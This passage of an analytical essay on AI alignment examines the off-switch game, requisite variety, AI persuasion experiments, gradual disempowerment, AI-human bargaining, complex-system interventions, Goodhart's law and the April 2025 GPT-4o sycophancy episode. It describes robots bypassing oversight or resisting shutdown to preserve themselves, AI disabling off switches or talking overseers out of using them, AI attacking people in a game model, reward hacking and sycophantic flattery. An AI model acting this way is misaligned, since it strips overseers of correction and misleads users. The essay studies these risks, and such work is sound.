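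LaCroix argues that such problems arise mainly from unequal information. For example, a car's owner may have to rely on a mechanic to know which parts it needs, and shareholders can't watch what a chief executive does all day. A principal who knew everything the agent knew and did could write a contract that made the agent behave exactly as the principal wished, however different their values were. Problems can also arise between parties who want the same thing. If one person picks a number and another has to guess it, with a prize for both if the guess is right, they will usually fail unless they can communicate. He concludes that robust alignment requires something like natural language, because people need it to convey complicated wishes.

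The number game supports Bruiger's point that shared values are not enough. The claim about contracts is less secure for AI, because it assumes that the principal can reward and punish. A homeowner who learns everything can withhold the fee, but someone who could see exactly what a superintelligence was doing might still be unable to stop it. Salib and Goldstein add that legal penalties would barely deter an AI that already expected its owners to switch it off. Bruiger is therefore right that an account of alignment has to include power as well as information.

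An AI also differs from an employee in that developers make it, whereas an employee arrives with interests of their own. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) say that for this reason there is no inherent misalignment between a person and an artificial agent. Misalignment arises because designers can't write a reward that gives the right behaviour in every situation, much as nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality. They ask whether a machine that takes this into account would let people switch it off.

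### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot's only goal is to do what is best for a particular person. It is considering an action but does not know how much the action would benefit or harm that person. It can act at once and bypass oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. The person knows which is true and blocks the action only if it is bad.

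| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The robot does best by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns about what the person wants from the person's decision, and if waiting does no harm in itself, this extra information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

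Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 10 = 8 − 10*e*

Waiting is worth more than the 6 from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.2. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the robot learns nothing about the person's wishes from the switch, and waiting is worth only 3.

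The threshold of 0.2 equals the chance that the action is bad. A robot that always acted at once would be wrong 20% of the time, so deferring to a person helps only if that person is wrong less often. If the robot learned enough to reduce its error rate to 5%, the person's would have to be below 5%. A robot therefore has less reason to defer to people as it gets better at working out what they want.

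It can be right for a robot not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. But a robot that overestimates its own accuracy is dangerous, because it will ignore people exactly when they need to correct it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since a robot with no information about what people want is useless. In their calculations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

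Those calculations use a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calls these assumptions unrealistic and extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The original analysis also treats the person as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide whether to act.

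### A robot with something to lose

The robot in this game doesn't care whether it exists. Suppose instead that it loses an amount *c* whenever someone switches it off, and go back to a person who never makes mistakes. That person will switch the robot off in the 20% of cases where the action is bad, so waiting is worth

8 − 0.2*c*

Acting at once is still worth 6. The robot therefore stops waiting once *c* is greater than 10.

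The threshold of 10 equals the harm the bad action would do. An infallible person intervenes only when the action is bad, so the robot is comparing that harm with the loss of its own existence. The probability that the action is bad does not affect the threshold. If that probability rose to 40%, acting would be worth 2 and waiting 6 − 0.4*c*, and the threshold would still be 10. Making this robot more uncertain about people's wishes would therefore not restore its willingness to wait. With *c* above 10, it would carry out an action it knew to be harmful rather than be switched off.

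Human error weakens the robot's reason to defer. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, they will switch the robot off in 26% of cases, including some where the action is good. Waiting is then worth 7 − 0.26*c*, and the robot stops deferring when *c* exceeds about 3.8.

Only the value that a robot places on its own existence counts toward *c*. Its usefulness to people doesn't, because an infallible person would already have taken that into account before pressing the switch. The autonomous agent that Bruiger describes is the extreme case, since its own existence is its only final goal. It would weigh benefits and harms to people only as far as they affected its survival. The game therefore supports his advice not to build such agents. But the original robot, which leaves its switch alone, is also an agent in the broad sense.

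### Keeping machines uncertain

In *Human Compatible*, Russell turns this idea into a general proposal for designing AI. Bruiger quotes its three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The coffee-fetching robot disabled its switch because it treated fetching coffee as its whole objective. A robot built on Russell's principles would consider that the person reaching for the switch might have a good reason.

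Bruiger objects that Russell calls for "provably beneficial" AI without supplying a proof, and that any future proof might rest on a faulty assumption. The theorem about infallible people proves much less, and it does rest on a false assumption, since no one is infallible. But because the assumption is explicit, others could relax it and calculate how much human error the result can tolerate. An informal argument for safety could contain the same mistake without anyone noticing.

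Bruiger also points out that human behaviour is inconsistent. The more erratic people seem, the less sure a machine should be about what they want, and the more often it should ask. He infers that the safety and usefulness of the design depend on how consistent people are. Judging by the game, the difficulty seems greater than he says. Inconsistent behaviour makes the machine more uncertain, which favours asking, but it also suggests that people make many mistakes, which favours ignoring their answers, and which effect is stronger depends on the numbers.

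He also objects that a machine can't help people reach a better state if it simply mimics their irrationality. Russell's third principle doesn't require mimicry, because it treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. If a chess player makes a move that loses her queen, a sensible observer concludes that she overlooked something, not that she wanted to lose it. But to draw such conclusions, the machine needs a theory of how people go wrong, and it may mistake an unusual preference for an error. Bruiger's related complaint, that a machine might learn only shallow preferences such as shopping habits, is a fair warning about the data companies collect most easily.

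Bruiger asks how a machine could ever verify that it had satisfied human preferences as fully as possible. It probably couldn't, but it only needs to judge which of its options looks best, and its remaining doubt gives it a reason to keep asking. He also remarks that serving humanity as a whole would be much harder than serving one person. This objection is harder to answer, because the game has only one person with one set of preferences. When two people want opposite things, the machine can be certain about what both want and still not know whose instruction to follow.

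Despite these objections, Bruiger concludes that it might be advisable to build this kind of uncertainty into AI systems. The proposal fits his view of tools, since Russell's machine has no preferences of its own to protect.

### Requisite variety

Some doubts about controlling a more capable agent are based on the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, formulated in the 1950s. The law comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and concerns a regulator meant to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in.

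Suppose a regulator has three possible responses to nine possible disturbances, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The regulator has to use at least one response for three or more disturbances, so there will be at least 9 / 3 = 3 different outcomes, whichever responses it chooses. To hold the outcome to a single state, it would need nine responses.

If the disturbances are what an AI might do and the responses are what its overseers might do, the law implies that a few countermeasures can't control every detail of a very versatile system's behaviour. People may still be able to control what matters, because overseers rarely need a single outcome, and "nobody gets hurt" covers an enormous number of them. An off switch also breaks the law's assumption, because it produces the same outcome whatever the machine was doing. People can reduce the number of disturbances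 too, for instance by disconnecting a system from the internet. Bruiger himself says that people control physical systems, other creatures and one another by containing their inputs and outputs.

Ashby's law compares numbers of options rather than levels of intelligence, so it gives no general reason why a less intelligent party can't control a more intelligent one. But it does suggest how relying on the switch could fail. Overseers have to tell when they should press it and when they shouldn't, and a capable system may do things that nobody has thought to watch for. If the system can also disable the switch or talk people out of pressing it, the overseers lose their only reliable response.

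### How well AI persuades people

Several recent experiments measure whether AI systems can persuade people. In the largest comparison with experts, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The systems included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

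In the experiments on attitudes, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a partner who argued for it. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether the partner was human. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

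| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use an average across experiments. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

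The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

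This result also counts against defining intelligence as power. The slowed-down AI ran on the same models and had the same knowledge, but it had less power over the people it talked to. If intelligence were power, slowing the AI's typing would have made it less intelligent.

In another experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. So the AI's advantage extends to what people do, at least when the amounts are very small.

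When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation changes most people's views only slightly in the long run, though nobody yet knows what years of daily conversations would do.

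There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but these reports don't measure how many votes the conversations change. The experimental conditions are also hard to reproduce, because few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

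In all these experiments, researchers chose what the AI argued for. The results are good evidence that AI could align people with a goal, but they don't show that any AI has tried to do so for a goal of its own. The more immediate risk is that some people will use AI to control others. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides in a political contest had equally persuasive systems, the companies supplying them could gain power, since they decide which positions their models will argue for.

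### Losing influence without a struggle

People could lose control without anyone persuading or attacking them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they depend on human beings. People deliberately steer these systems by voting and shopping. The systems' dependence on human work is a less visible influence, and Kulveit and colleagues say its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

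A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and can pay for it because other people need the customer's work. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work more cheaply, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would need its citizens' cooperation less and have less incentive to let them vote.

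Kulveit and colleagues think competition would drive the process. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose to one that didn't. People might try to protect their jobs through the state, but companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich in absolute terms while a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving people unable to afford necessities.

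This scenario could occur even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. None would need a bad final goal, a wish to survive or a plan to take over, so Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. The scenario would remain possible even if the orthogonality thesis were false in Bruiger's sense, because it requires only obedient tools.

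The argument depends on institutions following incentives closely, which is its weak point. Pensioners in many countries do no paid work but still have considerable political influence. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil income, though it was one before it found the oil and it still needs its citizens to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Strikes, unrest or a collapse in consumer demand could interrupt that progress, but only if they happened while people still had enough influence for them to matter.

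### Bargaining instead of control

Bruiger says people would have to negotiate with an AI that had purposes of its own, as they do with other humans and animals. Salib and Goldstein have worked out how this might go, starting from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would do better with a replacement that shares 80%, so it has a strong incentive to switch the first one off or reprogram it. A strategic AI would expect this and have an incentive to resist, which would give people another reason to act against it.

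They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a fight. Some invented payoffs illustrate this. Each cell lists the payoff for people first and the payoff for the AI second.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

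If the AI doesn't attack, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving the AI a right not to be shut down wouldn't reliably change this. People couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AI became more capable, and any gain for one side would be a loss for the other. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might then provide a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own ends. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but not a promise by either side not to destroy the other, because nobody would be left to sue.

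Repeated trade makes peace more valuable. If it adds 2 to each side's payoff when both stay peaceful, peace is worth 5, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 4. Neither side gains by attacking first. But a side that expects an attack still does better to fight, so mutual attack is also a stable outcome. In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the two sides would also need some reason to trust each other.

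The bargain should appeal to an AI with almost any final goal, good or bad, that resources help to achieve. A paperclip-maker, for example, could use extra computing power as well as anyone. But the proposal also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people assume, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving them the tasks at which its lead is smallest. Comparative advantage explains why trade is better than no trade, but not why an AI would prefer trade to seizing people's land and power stations, which it might be able to do with little loss if it were far stronger than humanity.

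Peaceful trade could also lead to the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. AI systems with property rights could gradually accumulate wealth and outbid people for energy and land through voluntary contracts. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not solve every problem, but see them as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI, since a court could enforce those duties by taking an AI's property.

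Totschnig, who argued that an autonomous AI would revise the goals its designers gave it, sees the problem as political. If nobody can fix a superintelligence's goals in advance, people will have to find a way to live peacefully with it while each side can hurt the other. Trying to control it might give it a reason to treat people as a threat, and so cause the catastrophe that control is meant to prevent. Giuffrida (2026), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, also treats alignment as diplomacy, but on the more speculative ground that all autonomous intelligence resists containment. Such a political settlement needs both sides to be vulnerable, because people would have little to offer a superintelligence that they could neither help nor harm.

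The philosopher Robert Sparrow draws a different political conclusion: he thinks concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence. He relies on the republican tradition, in which people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if they never use it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and so are people who depend on the goodwill of a superintelligence that cares about their welfare. If he is right, good final goals would not be enough to make a superintelligence acceptable.

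### One side designs the other

Developers can shape an AI system's interests, whereas talk of bargaining and mutual control suggests two parties whose interests are already formed. Developers choose an AI's training data, reward the behaviour they want, test the system in invented situations and can withdraw it if they dislike the results. No employer has such control over an employee, and no country has it over a rival. The off-switch game shows how much this control could matter, because designers who can leave out any stake in survival don't need to bargain with the machine over its shutdown.

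This is a good objection to treating struggle as inevitable. It applies most clearly to Salib and Goldstein, because their dilemma begins only once an AI with conflicting goals exists. They would answer that nobody yet knows how to ensure that AI systems have the goals people want. The experiments on emergent misalignment support that answer, since a little training on narrow examples changed models' behavior in ways that would surprise most developers. Designers have far more influence over an AI than it has over them, but much of that influence is imprecise.

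The advantage also belongs to a small number of people. Most users have less influence over a chatbot than it has over them. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day can't retrain it, inspect it or see the instructions its developer gave it, but it may influence what they buy and believe.

A system can have some influence even on its developers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model can get a higher rating by giving a better answer or by making a poor answer more convincing. If raters are as bad at spotting false claims as the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, training will sometimes reward the second, and developers will then be shaping the model with judgements it has already influenced.

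## Unforeseen consequences of intervening in complex systems

Bruiger also doubts that people can control AI for a reason that doesn't depend on a struggle between them. He writes that value alignment reflects "the general problem of interfering in complex systems", where any interference may have unforeseen effects. He adds that every system capable of learning is potentially unstable, and that intelligence doesn't prevent errors and can magnify their effects. If he is right, a machine with excellent final goals and no drive to survive could still do great damage, and so could the people trying to improve it.

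### What makes a system complex

A system is complex if its parts affect one another, effects feed back on their causes, and some effects take time to appear. Feedback and delay can lead to mistakes even in a shower with a long pipe. Someone who finds the water cold turns the tap, feels no change for twenty seconds, turns it further and gets scalded. A town or a forest has thousands of feedback loops like this, and they interfere with one another.

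*Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?*, a psychology paper on how people manage such systems, adds that the person in charge can't see all the connections, that the system changes even when nobody intervenes, and that there are usually several goals, which often conflict.

Bruiger's remark covers two risks. An AI might disrupt the world, for example by removing a predator from a fishery it manages. People might also disrupt the AI, for example by making it less honest when they retrain it to be more polite. As the AI becomes more intelligent, the first risk may shrink because it depends on how well the AI understands the world, but the second may grow because it depends on how well people understand the AI.

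### Dörner's simulated towns

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner wanted to know how people think when they have to act in a complex system. Dörner (1983) remarked in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* that politicians and managers don't like psychologists watching them, and that their biographies are often incomplete or false. So he put ordinary people in charge of computer-simulated places.

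In *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner describes one experiment set in Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa. Twelve participants had dictatorial powers and the task of improving the inhabitants' lives. Most succeeded at first by providing better medical care and more food, but then faced a famine. Some poisoned the rodents and monkeys that ate the crops. The insects these animals had kept down then multiplied, and leopards that had lost their prey attacked the cattle.

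A famine of this kind can follow years of food surpluses. Suppose a region has 1,000 people and food for 1,500. Medical care lets the population grow by 5% a year, while irrigation adds food for another 30 people a year. After ten years there are 1,629 people and food for 1,800, and there has been a surplus every year. After fourteen years there are 1,980 people and food for 1,920. A ruler who waits for the first shortage before acting has waited too long, because the children who will need food have already been born.

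In the better-known experiment, 48 participants each served as mayor of Lohhausen, a small simulated town, for ten simulated years spread over eight sessions. The simulation had more than 2,000 connected variables. Participants learned at the start, among other things, that many young people were unemployed, that the swimming pool needed new tiles, and that transport links to the surrounding area were poor. They could ask the experimenter anything and make any decisions they liked, and the computer calculated the results.

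Dörner compared the best mayors with the worst, since there was no pass mark to show exactly how many had failed. The best began by working out what they wanted. People often set comparative goals, such as making a suburb "more livable", which Dörner took as a sign that they don't yet know what they want. The worst mayors ran the town like a repair service, dealing with whatever problem was most conspicuous and dropping it when another caught their attention.

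Successful and unsuccessful mayors asked similar questions at first. Later, the successful mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions and tended to repeat the answers aloud. They also stayed with a subject longer and stopped more often to consider whether their way of working suited the problem. The unsuccessful mayors jumped between subjects or focused too narrowly on one detail.

Successful mayors also made more decisions than unsuccessful ones. They worked on more problems at once and supported each main measure with several smaller ones, such as a way of paying for the new housing. Most of the unsuccessful mayors' decisions were unconnected with one another. If interference were the main danger in a complex system, one would expect the mayors who made fewer decisions to do better.

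In Dörner's simulations, people who did badly were also more likely to become aggressive or avoid the problem. Some threatened to execute factory workers for "sabotage" when production fell. Others developed headaches, missed appointments, or wanted to discuss the experiment's purpose with the experimenter.

The good habits may have resulted from success rather than caused it. A mayor whose town is collapsing faces a new emergency every session and may jump between subjects for that reason. The two groups' questions began to differ only as the experiment went on, which fits either explanation. Comparing only the extremes also makes the differences look larger than they would across all 48 participants.

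### Whether intelligence helps

Dörner reported that neither intelligence nor education explained who did well in Lohhausen. Dörner and Funke repeat the finding in *Complex Problem Solving*, where they report that scores on ordinary IQ tests didn't predict success, but staying calm and switching easily between analytic and more holistic thinking did. This looks like good evidence for Bruiger, since it suggests that more intelligence would not make an AI a safer manager of complex systems.

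Later research weakens it considerably. According to *The Impact of Symmetry*, researchers traced the low correlations to flaws in the early simulations, whose scores were too unreliable to correlate strongly with anything. In better-designed simulations, performance correlated moderately to strongly with other cognitive abilities. When researchers measured intelligence broadly enough, skill at complex problems added nothing further to predictions.

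Dörner blames much of the trouble on how little new information people can take in and process at a time. An AI would have an advantage here, because a computer can track far more variables than a mayor can. But more processing power won't reveal a connection that nobody has recorded, or make a delayed effect arrive sooner. A very intelligent planner should therefore make fewer mistakes than people do, but still make some. It might also act on a larger scale, and Bruiger is right that people may be unable to detect its mistakes in time to correct them.

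### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Real cases are harder to interpret than simulations, in which the programmer decides what causes what. Macquarie Island, a nature reserve between Tasmania and Antarctica, is an example. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, people brought cats there in about 1820 and rabbits in 1878. The rabbits ate the vegetation and the cats ate the seabirds. From 1978, rangers released the Myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, almost every year. A programme to remove the cats ran from 1985 to 2000. Rabbit numbers then rose steeply, and the rabbits stripped hillsides that had taken twenty years to recover.

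Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, blamed the removal of the cats. They described a trophic cascade, in which a change at the top of a food chain affects the levels below it. Without cats, the number of rabbits increased, which left fewer plants.

In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in the same year that too much else had changed. Supplies of the virus became irregular in 1999. The manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000, and the rangers used it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Two decades of regrowth had given the rabbits plenty to eat, and warmer autumns may have helped their young survive. Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits, which had originally spread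 while the island was full of cats. By their figures, 2,000 adult females would produce almost 40,000 young in a year.

Bergstrom and colleagues answered with new calculations in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. They argued that cats had failed to stop the first rabbits because the cats then had plenty of seabirds to eat. They also added yearly counts of how many rabbits the rangers had hit with virus-soaked pellets. The absence of cats accounted for about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits, depending on which rabbit counts they used. The virus had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two analyses, and they called that effect small.

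That last judgement seems to understate the virus. The model predicts the logarithm of the number of rabbits. In the first analysis, the absence of cats adds 0.165 to this logarithm, which multiplies the number of rabbits by about 1.46. The figure for the virus, −0.00034, is the effect of a single hit, so about 485 hits in a year would cancel out the absence of cats, and the rangers' yearly totals ran into the hundreds. The cat variable also does little more than separate the years before and after the last cats died, so its estimated effect will include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time.

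Removing the cats probably contributed to the rise, but these data can't show how much. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, a 2020 paper on the island's albatrosses, lists all four causes without ranking them. It also puts the number of rabbits in 1977 at about 300,000, twice the highest figure that Dowding and colleagues give for those years, so even the size of the population is uncertain.

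The rise in rabbit numbers was partly foreseen. Dowding and colleagues point out that the 1996 plan for removing the cats included the possibility that rabbits would increase and a budget for controlling them with the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues reply that the plan covered this possibility in a single sentence and that its main concern was seabirds. Nobody had expected the virus, which came from only one supplier, to become unavailable.

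Both sides agree that the cats had to be removed. Dowding and colleagues cite an estimate that the cats killed about 60,000 seabirds a year, and by 2000 grey petrels had resumed breeding on the island after a gap of more than 80 years.

The island's managers later removed the rabbits, rats and mice as well. Bad weather cut short the first attempt to drop poison bait from helicopters in 2010, and scavenging birds died after eating poisoned carcasses. Before trying again in 2011, the managers released a different rabbit virus to leave fewer poisoned carcasses. Hunters with dogs then tracked down the surviving rabbits, and in 2014 the authorities declared the island free of all three species. The baiting killed more than 2,000 native birds in all, but the vegetation recovered.

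### What such cases can prove

Macquarie Island became famous because things went wrong there. Removing rats from Hawadax Island in Alaska also set off a trophic cascade, but few people outside ecology have heard of it, and the results were what ecologists had predicted. The rats had been eating shorebirds, so the small shore animals that the birds feed on had multiplied and grazed down the seaweed. *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal result in recovery* reports that eleven years after the rats had gone, the small animals had declined, the seaweed had spread and the shore resembled those of islands that never had rats.

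The difference in publicity can badly distort an estimate of risk. Suppose that 10 of 100 interventions fail, and that published accounts cover 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. A reader will find eight failures and nine successes, and may conclude that nearly half of all interventions fail when the true rate is 10%. To learn the true rate, researchers would need a list of interventions compiled before the results were known.

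A collection of disasters therefore shows that an intervention can have serious unforeseen effects, and sometimes shows how they arise, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Bruiger claims that such effects are possible, and the cases support that.

### Merton's causes

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton set out the main reasons why actions have unexpected results. The first is ignorance. People can't know everything relevant, and finding out more takes time they may need to act. The second is error, especially the habit of assuming that whatever worked before will work again. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider later ones. The fourth is that some people act on a basic value that seems to them to require the action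 regardless of its consequences.

His last cause, which arises only in systems that contain people, is that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. If forecasters announce that a road will be jammed on Friday, drivers may avoid it and leave it empty. A prediction about an AI could fail in the same way if the AI can read it. For example, developers who publish a test for dishonesty may later train a model on text that describes the test.

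Merton also warned against treating "unforeseen" as another word for "bad". Unexpected effects can be welcome, and people can foresee terrible ones. The distinction matters for Bruiger's argument because foresight helps only people who are willing to act on it. In Macquarie's case, ignorance explains the surprise about the virus, but it is less clear that it explains why the plan included so little about rabbits.

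### Goodhart's law

Many unforeseen effects come from the way people measure success. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For instance, schools that want high test scores teach to the test. Heylighen also mentions scientists, who can raise their publication count by splitting one solid result into several thin ones. A similar problem in AI, called reward hacking, occurs when a system earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

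The usual reason is that the measure leaves something out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this case mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people value several features of the world, and the machine's measure includes only some of them. Three further conditions matter:

- People always prefer more of each feature, if the others stay the same.
- All the features draw on limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
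- The machine goes on raising its measure for as long as it can.

Under these conditions, the machine eventually pushes every feature that the measure omits to its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to those features could raise the measure if used elsewhere.

Take a care home whose staff have 16 hours a day to divide between cleaning and keeping the residents company. Suppose that each doubling of the time spent on either adds one point to the residents' well-being, so that

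well-being = log<sub>2</sub>(hours of cleaning) + log<sub>2</sub>(hours of company)

An inspector measures only cleanliness, and a scheduling program sets the rota to maximise the inspector's score.

| Hours of cleaning | Hours of company | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 15.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The program helps at first, because the home was dirty. After 8 hours of cleaning, each further hour does more harm than good, although the inspector's score keeps rising. As the time for company approaches zero, well-being falls without limit.

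The harm depends on how much people lose when the missing feature runs out. If well-being were the sum of the square roots of the two numbers, it would start at about 5.5 and end at 4, which is worse but not catastrophic. If an hour of either always added one point, the total would stay at 16 however the staff spent their time, and the incomplete measure would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, what people lose from the neglected features must keep growing faster than what they gain from the measured ones.

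The theorem doesn't show that every incomplete measure is dangerous in practice. Every measure that people use leaves something out, and most work well enough because nobody maximises them fully. A human manager would probably notice that the residents were miserable and stop. The danger increases with the power of the maximiser, so the result matters more for a very capable AI than for a weak one.

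Heylighen goes further, arguing from the frame problem that nobody can write a complete measure for the real world. Following Ashby, he treats reaching a goal as keeping many variables within limits rather than maximizing one number. In the care home, requiring at least 4 hours of company for residents would stop the program at 12 hours of cleaning, where well-being is 5.6. Such limits make a poor measure much safer, but only for features that somebody thought to protect.

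### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The care home example shows an AI disrupting the world around it, but developers can also disrupt an AI by changing it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

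OpenAI had made several changes at once, intended to help the model take better account of users' feedback, make better use of what it remembered about them, and draw on more recent data. One change added a reward signal in training based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

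OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI later said that it was wrong to go with the evaluation and trial results over the testers' impressions.

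OpenAI's trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it depended on much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to please people will do well on a test of whether people are pleased. A measure not used in training, such as how often the model contradicted a user who was plainly wrong, would have been more informative.

OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

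This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake that it quickly corrected. The company has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs-up signal is only a plausible cause. Still, OpenAI admitted to ignoring a warning, and it had no obvious reason to invent that.

The case supports Bruiger's claim about learning systems. Several modest improvements interacted to produce behaviour that nobody wanted, much as training on insecure code can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. But researchers had described sycophancy in language models years earlier, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o. As on Macquarie Island, somebody had foreseen the side effect, but the planners gave it too little weight. In an earlier statement, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback,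 which is close to Merton's third cause.

### Whether to leave complex systems alone

Leaving a system alone also has consequences, and they can be just as hard to foresee, so none of this means that people should avoid intervening. If the rangers had left the cats on Macquarie Island, the cats would have gone on killing seabirds. A language model released without any adjustment after pretraining would continue whatever text it received, including a request for help with a crime. Whether to intervene depends on how the likely results of acting compare with those of not acting, allowing for unforeseen effects in both cases.

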